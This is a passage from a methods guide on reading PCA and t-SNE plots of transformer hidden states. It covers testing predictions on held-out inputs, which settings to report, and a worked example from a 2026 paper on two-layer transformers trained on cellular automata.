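6. Turn any pattern in the plot into a prediction that the full vectors could contradict.
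7. Keep every choice fixed and test the prediction on the inputs set aside.
8. If the claim is that the model uses the feature, change the hidden states and check whether the output changes as predicted.

In step 5, the quality measure should not depend on how well the colours separate, because the researcher would then be tuning the plot to give the expected answer. The share of preserved neighbours is safer because it is calculated without the labels.

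Fresh inputs matter most when the researcher has chosen among many options. Suppose all 33 layers of a model have the same true ARI, and the measured values vary independently with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best layer would then score about 6 points too high on average. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real error is probably smaller, but it always makes the claim look stronger. Measuring the chosen layer again on fresh inputs removes this error.

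A researcher with no particular feature in mind can begin with a t-SNE plot, read the sentences in each cluster, and name the clusters. Each name is a hypothesis, which the researcher then tests by following the procedure from step 1 with new inputs.

### What to report

A reader needs enough information to repeat the plot and to judge how much it omits:

- the model and training checkpoint, the layer and position of the states, and any averaging or normalisation
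- how the researcher chose the inputs, how many there are per class and per sequence, and which vectors the researcher removed
- for PCA, whether the vectors were centred or rescaled, the explained variance of each axis, and which other components the researcher examined
- for t-SNE, the perplexity, starting positions, number of iterations, exaggeration, learning rate, seed and software version, as well as the number of principal components kept beforehand and their explained variance
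- the number of layers, methods and settings tried, including those that showed nothing
- the scores in the full hidden space, with their baselines, and the share of neighbours the plot preserves
- the result on fresh inputs

Kazemian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Induction Heads*, give most of the relevant details for their t-SNE plots. They trained two-layer transformers on cellular automata. In the simplest version, a row of cells changes step by step, and each cell's next value, 0 or 1, depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. The model sees the first few steps and has to work out the rule. According to their theory, the three-cell neighbourhood should be readable from the hidden states after the first layer's MLP, and the next value after the second layer's attention. The clusters followed the neighbourhood at the first of these stages and the next value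 at the second.

For each of five stages in the network, Kazemian and colleagues plotted 6,400 vectors of 128 numbers, with 800 vectors from each of the eight possible neighbourhoods. In each set of 800, half had a next value of 0 and half had 1. Under any single rule the neighbourhood determines the next value, so without this balance the two could be confounded. They reduced the vectors to 50 principal components and ran t-SNE from PCA positions for 1,000 iterations, with perplexity 30 and seed 42. They also report the remaining options and that they drew the points in shuffled order. They ran t-SNE separately for each stage, so readers can compare which colours group together at each stage, but not where the groups are.

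Kazemian and colleagues warn that distances and clusters in the plots may be misleading, and that a lack of clear clusters does not mean the information is absent. For evidence, they rely on linear probes trained on some rules and tested on others. They also blocked the model's attention to the cells it should need according to the theory. Accuracy fell, while blocking the same number of random cells had little effect. This supports the theory about where the model gets its information, but testing whether the model uses the clusters would require changing the hidden states.

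The plots use a single perplexity and seed, and the listed settings don't include how much variance the 50 components explain. Neither limitation weakens the main result, because the probes used all 128 numbers.
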